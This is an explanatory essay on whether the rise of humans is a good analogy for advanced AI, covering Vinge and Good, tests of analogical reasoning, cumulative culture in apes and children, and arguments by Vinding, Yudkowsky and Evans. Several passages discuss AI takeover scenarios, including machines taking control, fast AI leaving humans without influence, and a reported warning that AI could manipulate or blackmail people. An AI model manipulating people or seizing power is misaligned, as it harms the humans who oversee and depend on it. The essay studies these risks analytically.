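# Comparing the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of human intelligence

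## What is being compared, and how such a comparison can be tested

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that humanity was on the edge of "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than ours, and he looked for a precedent in evolution rather than in the history of machines. Other writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also argued that advanced AI resembles a second intelligence entering the world, so the emergence of humans among the other animals is a better guide to it than the arrival of electricity or steam power. Some people who build AI still describe it in similar terms. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" that warned of an "alien intellect"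 beyond human abilities, as the newspaper Mint reported in *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail humans*.

Vinge based his argument on the speed of problem-solving. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that a machine that ran such trials much faster than humans would open a gap like the one between humans and the lower animals. He thought such a mind could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

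Vinge quoted an earlier version of the idea from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Human evolution plays no part in his argument, which relies only on the definition of the machine and an unstated assumption that after each improvement, the next is still achievable.

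A few years earlier, Good (1962) had observed that evolution spent only its last million years or so on creatures in human form, and inferred that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. Alan Turing had gone further in 1951, as Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think, and that people should expect them to take control.

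Good and Vinge agreed about the mechanism but disagreed about the danger. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, on the condition that the machine is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### Four claims under one comparison

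Writers use the comparison to support four claims: the change will be large, it will be sudden, nobody can foresee much of what follows, and it will endanger humans. Vinge made all four within a few pages. He expected a world as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. He thought the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", described science-fiction writers who could no longer imagine what would come after the change, and counted human extinction among the possible outcomes.

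Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Farming changed nearly everything about how people lived, yet it took thousands of years to spread. A patient may have no idea what a surgeon will do next and still wake up in better health. AI could also displace people gradually, in ways economists had predicted for years, which would be dangerous without being sudden or surprising.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, made a similar separation for the "technological singularity", Vinge's name for the event. After years of gathering papers from both sides, Eden found that every careful account combined superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but rejects the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier increases in complexity on a cosmic scale. But a step can be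 ordinary on that scale and still overturn human affairs, so his objection is a reason to doubt that the event would be unique but has little bearing on whether anyone should worry. People who expect a discontinuity also disagree about how long it would last, with Eden's examples ranging from a few hours to several decades.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, which affects what the human precedent can show. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and kept "strong" superhumanity for a mind that differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If he was right, the rise of humans is a precedent only for strong superhumanity, since humans differ from chimpanzees in more than speed. But his evolutionary argument was about running the same trials faster. He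 never quite reconciled that argument with his distinction, and later versions of the comparison are often ambiguous in the same way.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans, or large human organisations, at nearly all of that work. Takeoff is the period, short or long, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Definitions also differ in whom they compare the machine with. Good compared his machine with any one person, however clever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". A machine could therefore meet Good's standard and still fall far short of Muehlhauser and Salamon's.

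### Comparisons in AI policy

Analogies for AI are common in policy debates. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. The list has no separate entry for the rise of humans. The closest entries are "alien", "mind children" and "next evolutionary stage or successor". The list also includes "the new electricity", nuclear weapons, and a revolution on a par with agriculture or industry.

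Each analogy draws attention to some policy problems more than others. According to Maas, describing AI as a successor draws attention to long-run history and posthumanist ethics, while comparing it to electricity draws attention to widespread use, the distribution of gains and inequality. This effect can be modest. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The virus group gave more weight to public-health measures than the beast group did. Most of the virus group still preferred law and order, but by a smaller majority.

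Research on AI metaphors is growing quickly. The blog Making Science Public (2025) counted dozens of new papers barely a year after its first attempt at a list. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from a nationally representative sample of more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has had the closest scrutiny. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found by searching academic databases and the web. The studies cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Researchers justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies have civilian and military uses, give strategic advantage and could do harm on a global scale. They concede that nuclear weapons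 are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses across the economy, and that inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. They also acknowledge that private companies lead AI development, and that governments have had no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima to bring them to a common view of the risk.

Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that much of its usefulness does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for deterrence, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of analogies as a source of ideas, since a proposal for inspecting AI chips can be judged on its merits wherever its author found it. But someone who forecasts that AI will take over quickly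 because humans did is also using the analogy as evidence, so the forecast depends on how similar the two cases are. The evidence is also thin. Hatz repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the reviewed authors, that nuclear history is a sample of one, and the same is true of the rise of humans.

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a way of framing a debate, but all four of Vinge's claims are predictions, which can be wrong.

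*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (Windows on Theory, 2023) argues more broadly that modern AI is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to predict confidently from any precedent. The post criticizes articles that call AI "nothing new", but its objection applies equally to Vinge. The objection is a reason for low confidence in every comparison, but it doesn't help in choosing between them, and people who make plans about AI will keep using precedents, usually without checking them.

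### How to test an argument from analogy

Philosophers call the known case in an analogy the source and the unknown case the target. Here the source is the rise of humans and the target is advanced AI. The general form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets it out, is short. Let P stand for the features that source and target share, and Q for some further feature of the source:

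- The source has P and Q.
- The target has P.
- So, plausibly, the target has Q, or something like Q.

The conclusion of an argument by analogy never follows with certainty. Nobody has found a general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees with John Norton that no such rule exists.

The strength of an analogy depends on how features are related, not on how many resemblances we can count. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements look alike. So the fact that AI runs on silicon and humans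 on neurons does not by itself settle whether the comparison holds. That difference becomes relevant if the link between intelligence and power turns out to depend on bodies, lifespans or something else that AI lacks.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, turned this into a usable test in 1966. She wrote the source and the target in two columns. Reading across the page gives the similarities and differences. Reading down a column gives the causes: which features of the case produce which others. Hesse required a causal link, within the source, between the shared features and the one that the argument carries over, and she ruled out any argument where a known difference removes an essential part of that link. (She wanted observable similarities as well, a condition that later writers have mostly dropped because many good analogies in mathematics and physics do without them.)

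In Paul Bartha's 2010 version, one first states exactly how the shared features lead to the further feature in the source, then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target. A critical disanalogy is a difference that removes something the connection requires, so which differences are critical depends on the conclusion.

The same similarities can strongly support one conclusion and barely support another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth. Like the Earth, Mars orbits the sun, turns on its axis, is subject to gravity and has at least one moon. These similarities strongly support the conclusion that Mars has day and night, because rotation in sunlight causes day and night on Earth and no known difference between the planets interferes. They give almost no support to the conclusion that Mars has life,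 because rotation and a moon do little to explain why the Earth has life. Liquid water explains much more, and the cold, dry surface of present-day Mars lacks it.

A closer resemblance can weaken an argument. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay pointed to microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes as a reason to think that Mars might have simple life. The Antarctic case supports life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago better than life on Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely.

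Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans confirmed this. Nobody can run such a trial on a superintelligence before one exists. The analogy with human intelligence may show only that a possibility is worth taking seriously, but without a trial it is tempting to treat the analogy as evidence of how probable that possibility is.

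For the rise of humans, the test has to begin again with each claim:

| Claim about AI | What happened in the human case | What would have to carry over | A difference that could break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Humans came to reshape most of the planet | Greater intelligence brings greater power over the world | AI enters a world that already has science, states and industry |
| Sudden | Human power grew quickly by the standards of evolution | Small gains in ability can have very large effects | Chips, electricity and experiments take time |
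| Hard to foresee | No other animal could anticipate cities or antibiotics | The gap between AI and humans is of a similar kind | Humans can theorise about AI and inspect it |
| Dangerous | Many species lost their habitat, or died out | AI has goals that conflict with human ones | People choose how to train AI; evolution chose nothing |

Vinge saw the last of these differences. He wrote that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them see competition as deadly, and that a creature "built de novo" might be much more benign. He did not rely on this, and just one of the remaining routes to conflict would be enough to make the reassurance worthless.

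### The human case in dates

"The rise of humans" covers several events that happened far apart in time. The dates below are approximate, and the older ones change as researchers find new fossils.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 to 7 million | The human line separates from the line that leads to chimpanzees |
| From about 2.5 million | Brains grow, from about 400–500 cubic centimetres in early human relatives towards today's average of about 1,350 |
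| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* appears in Africa, with a brain about as large as ours |
| 60,000 | The main expansion out of Africa gathers pace |
| 12,000 | Farming begins in the Middle East |
| 250 | Industry takes off in Britain |

How sudden the rise of humans looks depends on the starting point. After the split with chimpanzees, little happened for millions of years, and then one species spread across the planet in the last twentieth of the time. The rise looks slower if we count from the first *Homo sapiens*, because about 96 per cent of the history of the species had passed before anyone farmed, and industry occupies less than a thousandth of it. Foragers did reach Australia and the Americas, and they probably helped to wipe out many of the large animals there. But for most of their existence, humans with brains as large as ours were fairly rare mammals with stone tools, and an observer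 in 200,000 BC would have had little reason to expect them to dominate the Earth.

This delay is hard to explain on Vinge's account. If the ability to try things out in the head set humans apart, it should have had its full effect soon after the brain that supports it evolved, but some ten thousand generations passed first. Perhaps the brain kept changing in ways not reflected in its size, or farming was not possible until the climate stabilized after the last ice age. The other possibility is that a large brain was not enough, and that people first had to accumulate something that no single brain could produce.

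## What made humans powerful: individual brains or accumulated culture

Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge that grows across generations until no individual could have invented it alone. A hunter who makes a bow follows a design that many people improved before him and that he would be unlikely to invent by himself in one lifetime. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the theory in the 1980s. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, because each generation starts where the last one stopped instead of slipping back. Joseph Henrich brought the idea to a wide readership in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

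Vinge relied on the rival explanation, that humans took over because each of them is cleverer than any other animal. If human power came from better brains, a machine that thinks better than any person should gain power over people more or less by itself. If it came from culture, a brilliant machine on its own would be less likely to gain that power, and how AI systems learn from people and from each other would matter a great deal.

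### Counting neurons

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and textbooks long described it as exceptional in its construction as well. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by counting cells. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a uniform liquid, so that a count of a small sample gives the total. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that primates pack neurons more economically than rodents do. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about eleven times as large, while a rodent brain would have to be 35 times as large. By the primate rule, a brain of human size should have 93 billion neurons. The real figure is about 86 billion. The cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the work of thinking, has about 16 billion where the rule predicts 25 billion. (The cortex figure is rough. *The uniqueness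 of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion.)

Humans therefore have an ordinary primate brain, but it is the largest of its kind, which is still an advantage. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion. A high total is not enough by itself. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

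Herculano-Houzel points out that humans have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have roughly three times as many as baboons, yet gorillas have not come to dominate baboons. Having three times as many neurons therefore doesn't seem enough by itself to explain why humans dominate the planet. She suggests that ability may rise faster than the number of neurons, or jump at some threshold, so that tripling the neurons in a large brain adds more ability than tripling them in a small one. This is possible, but it is a conjecture that the cell counts can't confirm.

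*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about other species. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards and lions but do not dominate them, and the cats sometimes kill chimpanzees. The opening poster, who admits to being no expert, sees no general pattern of the cleverest animal in a place controlling it. Greater intelligence seems to bring animals only modest power, with humans as the one enormous exception. An explanation of human power therefore has to be one that doesn't apply equally to gorillas and baboons.

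### Children, apes and a puzzle box

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, they should outperform them by a similar margin at every kind of task. If humans specialise in learning from each other, their lead should appear first in social tasks, before school and writing have had time to affect a child. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. All of them did the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, and six were about other people, such as working out what an experimenter was trying to do.

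| Correct responses (per cent) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging which tools would work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after seeing it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

The children and the chimpanzees scored the same on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. The gap was by far the widest in copying a solution that somebody had just demonstrated, the skill cumulative culture depends on most.

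The children and chimpanzees tied on physical reasoning on average, but the children did better on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concede that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children, although the apes were used to people. The difference in age seems more important, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains had years left to grow. The results show that the human lead in social learning comes early, but not that adults without culture would have no lead in physical reasoning. Nobody could ethically test that by raising children without culture.

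In 2012 Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tried to observe the ratchet. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each of which had to be solved before the next. Sliding a door gave a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got larger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

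Thirty-three chimpanzees in four groups had 30 hours with the box. One reached the last stage, and four others reached the middle one. The team then trained a female from each of four more groups to work the whole box, but their companions did little better after watching them. Capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and two reached the middle stage, but none reached the last. The 35 children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours, and 15 of them solved the last stage.

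The children also treated the box as a shared task. The observers counted 23 cases of one child telling another what to do ("push that button there") and 215 of a child giving a sticker away. They never saw a chimpanzee or a monkey give food away voluntarily. All 15 children who finished the box had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied others. Of the eight who solved nothing, seven had received no instruction or gifts and had not mostly copied others. Dean and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as dominant animals keeping the box to themselves or theft making the effort pointless, and found little support for them.

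The study was small and its evidence about the children is correlational, so a popular child might have received more help and also been quicker. The contrast between the species is much harder to explain away, though it may be a difference of degree. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner agrees that humans are far better at cumulative culture but doubts that the data rule it out in chimpanzees.

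Fieldwork also gives reasons to doubt that cumulative culture is unique to humans. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's argument, based on more than 30 years of observation in the wild, that local ways of cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching underground termites look like refinements of techniques that chimpanzees share more widely. He inferred this history, since no one saw the refinements accumulate. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* and found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to work out for themselves.

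A modest difference in how much knowledge each generation passes on can produce a huge difference in how much a species accumulates. If each generation passes on a fraction *f* of its techniques and adds *i* new ones, the stock settles at *i*/(1 − *f*). A species that adds ten techniques per generation ends up with 20 if it passes on half of what it knows, 100 if it passes on 90 per cent, and 1,000 if it passes on 99 per cent, even though its inventors are equally clever in all three cases. Real cultures are more complicated, partly because old inventions help people make new ones and partly because people choose what to copy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cumulative Culture* notes that people tend to copy whoever appears most successful, which preserves the better variants. But the simple model shows how one species could have only a little culture for millions of years while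 another accumulated enough to fill libraries, without a vast difference between their brains.

### Islands and fishing gear

On this account, technology should also depend on how many people can learn from each other. A larger population will have more good ideas and better experts to copy. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this with the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts, according to a newspaper column by the science writer Matt Ridley. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd report that islands with small populations had simpler gear, and they conclude that groups with similar mental abilities can leave very different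 archaeological remains.

Ten island groups are a small sample, and two earlier tests had found no such relationship. Kline and Boyd answered that those tests studied peoples on continents, who could pick up ideas from neighbours whom the researchers had not counted. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* later found the relationship among small-scale farmers and herders. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion about the archaeological record.

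An experiment with paper planes also went against the theory. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants who could learn from one earlier maker improved the distance their planes flew, but those who could learn from two or four did not. People with more examples to study may have had too much to hold in mind. The paper also disputes an example often used to support the theory, the claim that Tasmanians lost much of their technology after the sea cut them off from Australia. They lost simple bone tools but kept making canoes, clothes and stone tools.

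So the effect of population size is unsettled. The case for culture doesn't depend on it, because people with brains much like ours have lived with both stone tools and steel ones. The difference between those ways of life is far larger than any difference in the Pacific data.

The two explanations are compatible, because culture depends on individual brains being able to copy, speak and teach, and children are born ready to develop these abilities. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes a hypothesis in which culture drove much of the threefold growth of the human brain. Useful knowledge gave an advantage to better learners, who then accumulated more of it. Henrich's favourite example, according to a summary posted to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, is knowing how to prepare food, which let people manage with smaller stomachs and larger brains. Taken together,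 the evidence most plausibly suggests that evolution improved a set of abilities step by step until people accumulated knowledge faster than they lost it. After that, human power could keep growing with little further change to the brain. This would explain the long delay between large brains and farming better than Vinge's account does.

### Why the gap might not open a second time

Some critics of the comparison argue mainly from the importance of culture. In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that human intelligence resides largely in civilisation rather than in individual brains. He thought a lone machine was as unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion as a lone human brain is to redesign itself. In his view, I. J. Good's argument for such an explosion leaves out the books, tools and colleagues that a designer needs to design anything.

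Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied within weeks. According to the opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he countered several of Chollet's arguments by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The comparison has force because chimpanzees can live among humans without acquiring their civilisation. The chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with people, yet none of them will learn chemistry. Individual brains must therefore account for part of the difference. This shows that a good brain is necessary, which Chollet could accept. Yudkowsky's case for a rapid takeover by one machine also requires a good brain to be sufficient, and the long delay before farming counts against that.

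The philosopher Magnus Vinding made the fullest version of the cultural argument in 2020. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, rejects the idea that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Two things give modern humans their enormous lead over chimpanzees: symbolic language, which makes science possible, and technology that people keep improving.
2. Chimpanzees have neither of these, so the gap is a "zero-to-one difference".
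3. A step from nothing to something can happen only once. Later minds can refine physics or harvest more energy, but they can't bring the first science or the first cumulative technology into the world.
4. AI therefore can't open a gap over humans like the one that humans opened over chimpanzees.

Vinding places both steps between early and modern humans, and attributes them to thousands of years of culture. He concludes that humans already have general theories, from physics to economics, that would help them understand a more capable mind. He also thinks that people who credit human power to the brain alone will overrate what a single improved machine could do, and so will expect AI to take off suddenly in one place. He adds that none of this justifies complacency about the risks.

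Vinding's weakest premise is that chimpanzees have no language or cumulative culture. If they have traces of cumulative culture, as Boesch and Horner suspect, the human lead grew out of a difference in degree, and a further difference in degree might produce another large lead. Vinding could reply that wild chimpanzees have no real counterpart to language, which would save only that half of the premise.

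A more serious problem with Vinding's argument is that a gap of another kind would not necessarily be smaller. When British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803, they and the Aboriginal Tasmanians had the same brains, and both had language, teaching and technology from their ancestors. Within a few decades the settlers had taken the island, and violence and disease had killed most of its original people, even though the gap between the two societies was entirely one of quantity, in Vinding's sense. His argument works well against the claim that humans would find AI as incomprehensible as chimpanzees find human politics, but much less well against the claim that AI could take power from humans.

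He also uses chess ratings to compare the range of human ability with the room above it. On the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games from the difference between two players' ratings, an early beginner scores around 300 and an expert at least 2,000. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put the best possible machine at about 3,600. The gap between beginner and champion is more than three times the gap between champion and the best possible machine. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. These numbers are inconsistent with the popular picture in which a village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side, with a vast space above them for machines.

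But a 700-point gap means that the best human would score about 1.5 per cent against the machine. Chess also compresses differences at the top, because two players who make no mistakes will probably draw however well either understands the game. Scientific research has no such obvious ceiling. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game, and his example shows that human abilities cover a wide range. It also shows that a player can lose almost every game to an opponent only a short way above them on the scale.

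### Copying, sharing and speed

AI does not have to wait as long as humans did for culture to accumulate, because companies train language models on the writing of a civilisation that already has science. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* includes one contributor's thought experiment about someone in 1950 who has the computers and code for a modern model. Without the internet to train it on, that person might not get it to do very much. If the example is right, it supports the cultural explanation. It also removes one reason people might find that explanation reassuring, because the first humans with large brains had nothing to read, whereas an AI system has been trained on more text than any person could read before it starts work.

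A zero-to-one step may be behind us, but AI could accumulate knowledge in several ways that humans cannot, according to contributors to the same discussion. It takes 20 to 30 years to turn a newborn into an expert, and the expertise dies with the expert. A company can copy a trained AI system in minutes, skills included, and run as many copies as its computers allow. Each copy even has the system's skills of the kind that humans need years of apprenticeship to learn because nobody can put them fully into words. A single system can also be competent in many fields, so it can notice when a result in one field is useful in another, which can take human specialists decades. Its owners can also make it run faster by giving it more computing power.

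In the simple model of culture above, exact copying means that *f* equals one. The stock of knowledge then keeps growing for as long as anyone adds to it, instead of settling at a fixed level. Humans already come close to exact copying with books and hard disks, so the larger change may be in the time and effort that learning takes. Libraries preserve knowledge, but each generation has to spend its youth absorbing a small part of it.

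Copying a system is easy, but combining what the copies learn afterwards is harder. What one copy learns on a job reaches the others only if someone stores it where they can read it or trains a new version on it. Copies of one system are also likely to share its blind spots. Ten thousand of them may give much the same answer, while ten thousand people may make different mistakes, a few of which turn out to be discoveries. If the paper-plane experiment is any guide, even varied output is of little use to a learner who can't sort the good from the bad. The contributor who began the discussion accepted that AI could be much better than humans at accumulating knowledge, but was unsure how much this would matter compared with the earlier step from hardly accumulating knowledge at all to doing so as humans do.

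Another contributor, who agrees with Vinding that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, concludes that speed is the only advantage left. To illustrate how much speed alone could do, a contributor to the discussion imagines waking for one day each month while everyone else carries on working, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few waking days.

That seems too quick, because five waking days would cover five months, and people who return from five months at sea usually catch up. But after one waking year, 30 years would have passed, and after ten, 300. You would then be like someone from the 1720s arriving today. You could still learn modern science, since nothing would be wrong with your brain, but a four-year degree would take 120 years of everyone else's time. The field would have moved on before you graduated, and your knowledge would always be out of date.

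You would lose influence much sooner than you lost the ability to understand. From the first month, other people would make decisions without you on 29 days out of 30. Even if they explained everything honestly each time you woke up, they would already have acted. People could lose control in much the same way to minds no deeper than their own. Vinge would have called such minds only weakly superhuman, but his example of a sped-up dog's mind is a poor guide to them because dogs, unlike humans, don't accumulate knowledge.

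The contributor added that the example works only if the whole world is full of fast AIs. The power in the thought experiment comes from a fast society, and human power also came from society. A single fast system among slow humans would be more like one person who stays awake while everybody else sleeps for 29 days out of 30. That person could read, plan and write a great deal, but crops would grow at the usual rate, the sleepers would still own the laboratories, and anything that needed their help would have to wait.

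### Societies of machines

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the sociologist James Evans and his coauthors, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of connecting minds. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people accumulate knowledge, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from a society of humans and very many AI agents, rather than from a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone. These agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and they can copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem and then combine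 the results.

Some of this history is contested. Herrmann and colleagues mention other theorists who think primate intelligence evolved because seasonal fruit and hidden food were hard to find. But the evidence from apes and children fits the part about language and culture well.

In a separate study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and their co-workers also claim to find a society inside individual AI systems. They examined two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. The working reads like an argument among several people who question a step, object to it, check it and settle on an answer. The researchers call this a "society of thought". To test whether the arguing helped, they prompted and strengthened it. They report that this conversational structure explains the models' advantage on hard problems. They also say that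 it increases when developers train a model with rewards for correct answers alone.

These results only weakly support the forecast. Checking and doubting one's own work helps with hard problems, and the models learned to write from human text, where doubt often takes the form of dialogue. The same behaviour could just as well come from a single reasoning process that checks its work in the language of debate. Even if there are several voices, they are inside one system that one company trained and owns, so they would not reassure someone who fears a single powerful machine.

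The historical argument also has a gap. Applying the test that Hesse and Bartha proposed means asking why earlier advances were social. This must be largely because individual humans could not grow much. The brain has to fit through a birth canal, speech is slow, and people die after a few decades. Since no one could build a bigger brain, people made progress by connecting more brains. Developers can make a single AI system larger, run it for longer and give it more memory, so this reason for social progress is weaker for AI. It still applies to some extent, because a large problem is often easier to solve in parts, and developers' use of many agents at once suggests that they find this too. The next advance could well involve both larger individual systems and more of them working together.

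Evans had earlier written *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi. The paper compares large models with writing, print and markets. It argues that they are a way for people to use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. This is a good description of where a language model's knowledge comes from. It is a less natural description of a system that copies itself, hands out tasks and pursues a goal for hours, because writing and print do none of these things. The 2026 article describes billions of interacting minds and treats AI systems as members of society, so it is closer to Vinge's newcomers than the 2025 paper was.

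Evans and colleagues call their vision neither utopian nor dystopian, but they give some reasons to hope that a social intelligence explosion would be milder than one centred on a single mind. In a society of many agents, power need not belong to a single agent, and humans would take part throughout. Societies also restrain their members through courts, markets and professional roles, which can work even if some of the people in them aren't virtuous. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for AI agents, including AI systems that check others on behalf of the public. For example, a labour department's system might audit a company's hiring software for unfair treatment.

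The human precedent gives little reason to think that power is less dangerous when it comes from culture and cooperation than when it comes from individual genius. The hunters who probably helped to exterminate the mammoths were ordinary people who had learned from their parents and worked in groups. If culture and cooperation made humans powerful, they also enabled humans to do this damage to other species. Rivalry among human groups didn't protect the animals, and it may have increased the killing, because a group that spared its prey left more for its neighbours.

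Institutions restrain power, but mostly on behalf of those who have some standing in them. In some colonies, courts settled disputes between settlers while the original inhabitants could not give evidence. Humans would start in a much better position than those inhabitants in a society of AI agents, since humans own the machines and write the rules. But they would need to keep that position while the agents did more of the work, at a speed that left people in the place of the monthly sleeper or the Sumerian scribe. The scribe was useful to a system he didn't understand, and he had some security because it could not run without people like him.

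## Whether the human advance was sudden, and whether AI's must be

The rise of humans looks gradual if we measure brains but abrupt if we measure power. "Sudden" can also mean either that a change takes little time or that it is a discontinuity, a jump in ability much larger than the preceding trend would have predicted. Savings that double every year, for example, grow quickly but without any discontinuity.

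### Returns to better brains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much work each further improvement to a mind takes. A machine that tries to redesign itself will soon stall if every step takes ten times as much work as the one before, but it can keep going if the amount stays level. Only the hominids, the human line and its extinct relatives, went from the ape level to the human level, so he looked to their evolution for evidence of how the work changes from step to step.

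Yudkowsky found no sign that the steps toward human intelligence became harder. *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* in about 1.8 million years, less time than *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative with a smaller brain. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's (three is the more usual estimate), so brains did not have to become a hundred times larger. Evolution made these advances without planning, by keeping lucky mutations. Because engineers can plan, he expects the same advances to be no harder for them, and he sees no reason why progress should become harder just as machines reach the human level.

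He writes that he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. This is hard to check against real AI because language models never passed through the intermediate stage he describes. They could write passable essays before any machine could do much of what a *Homo erectus* did every day.

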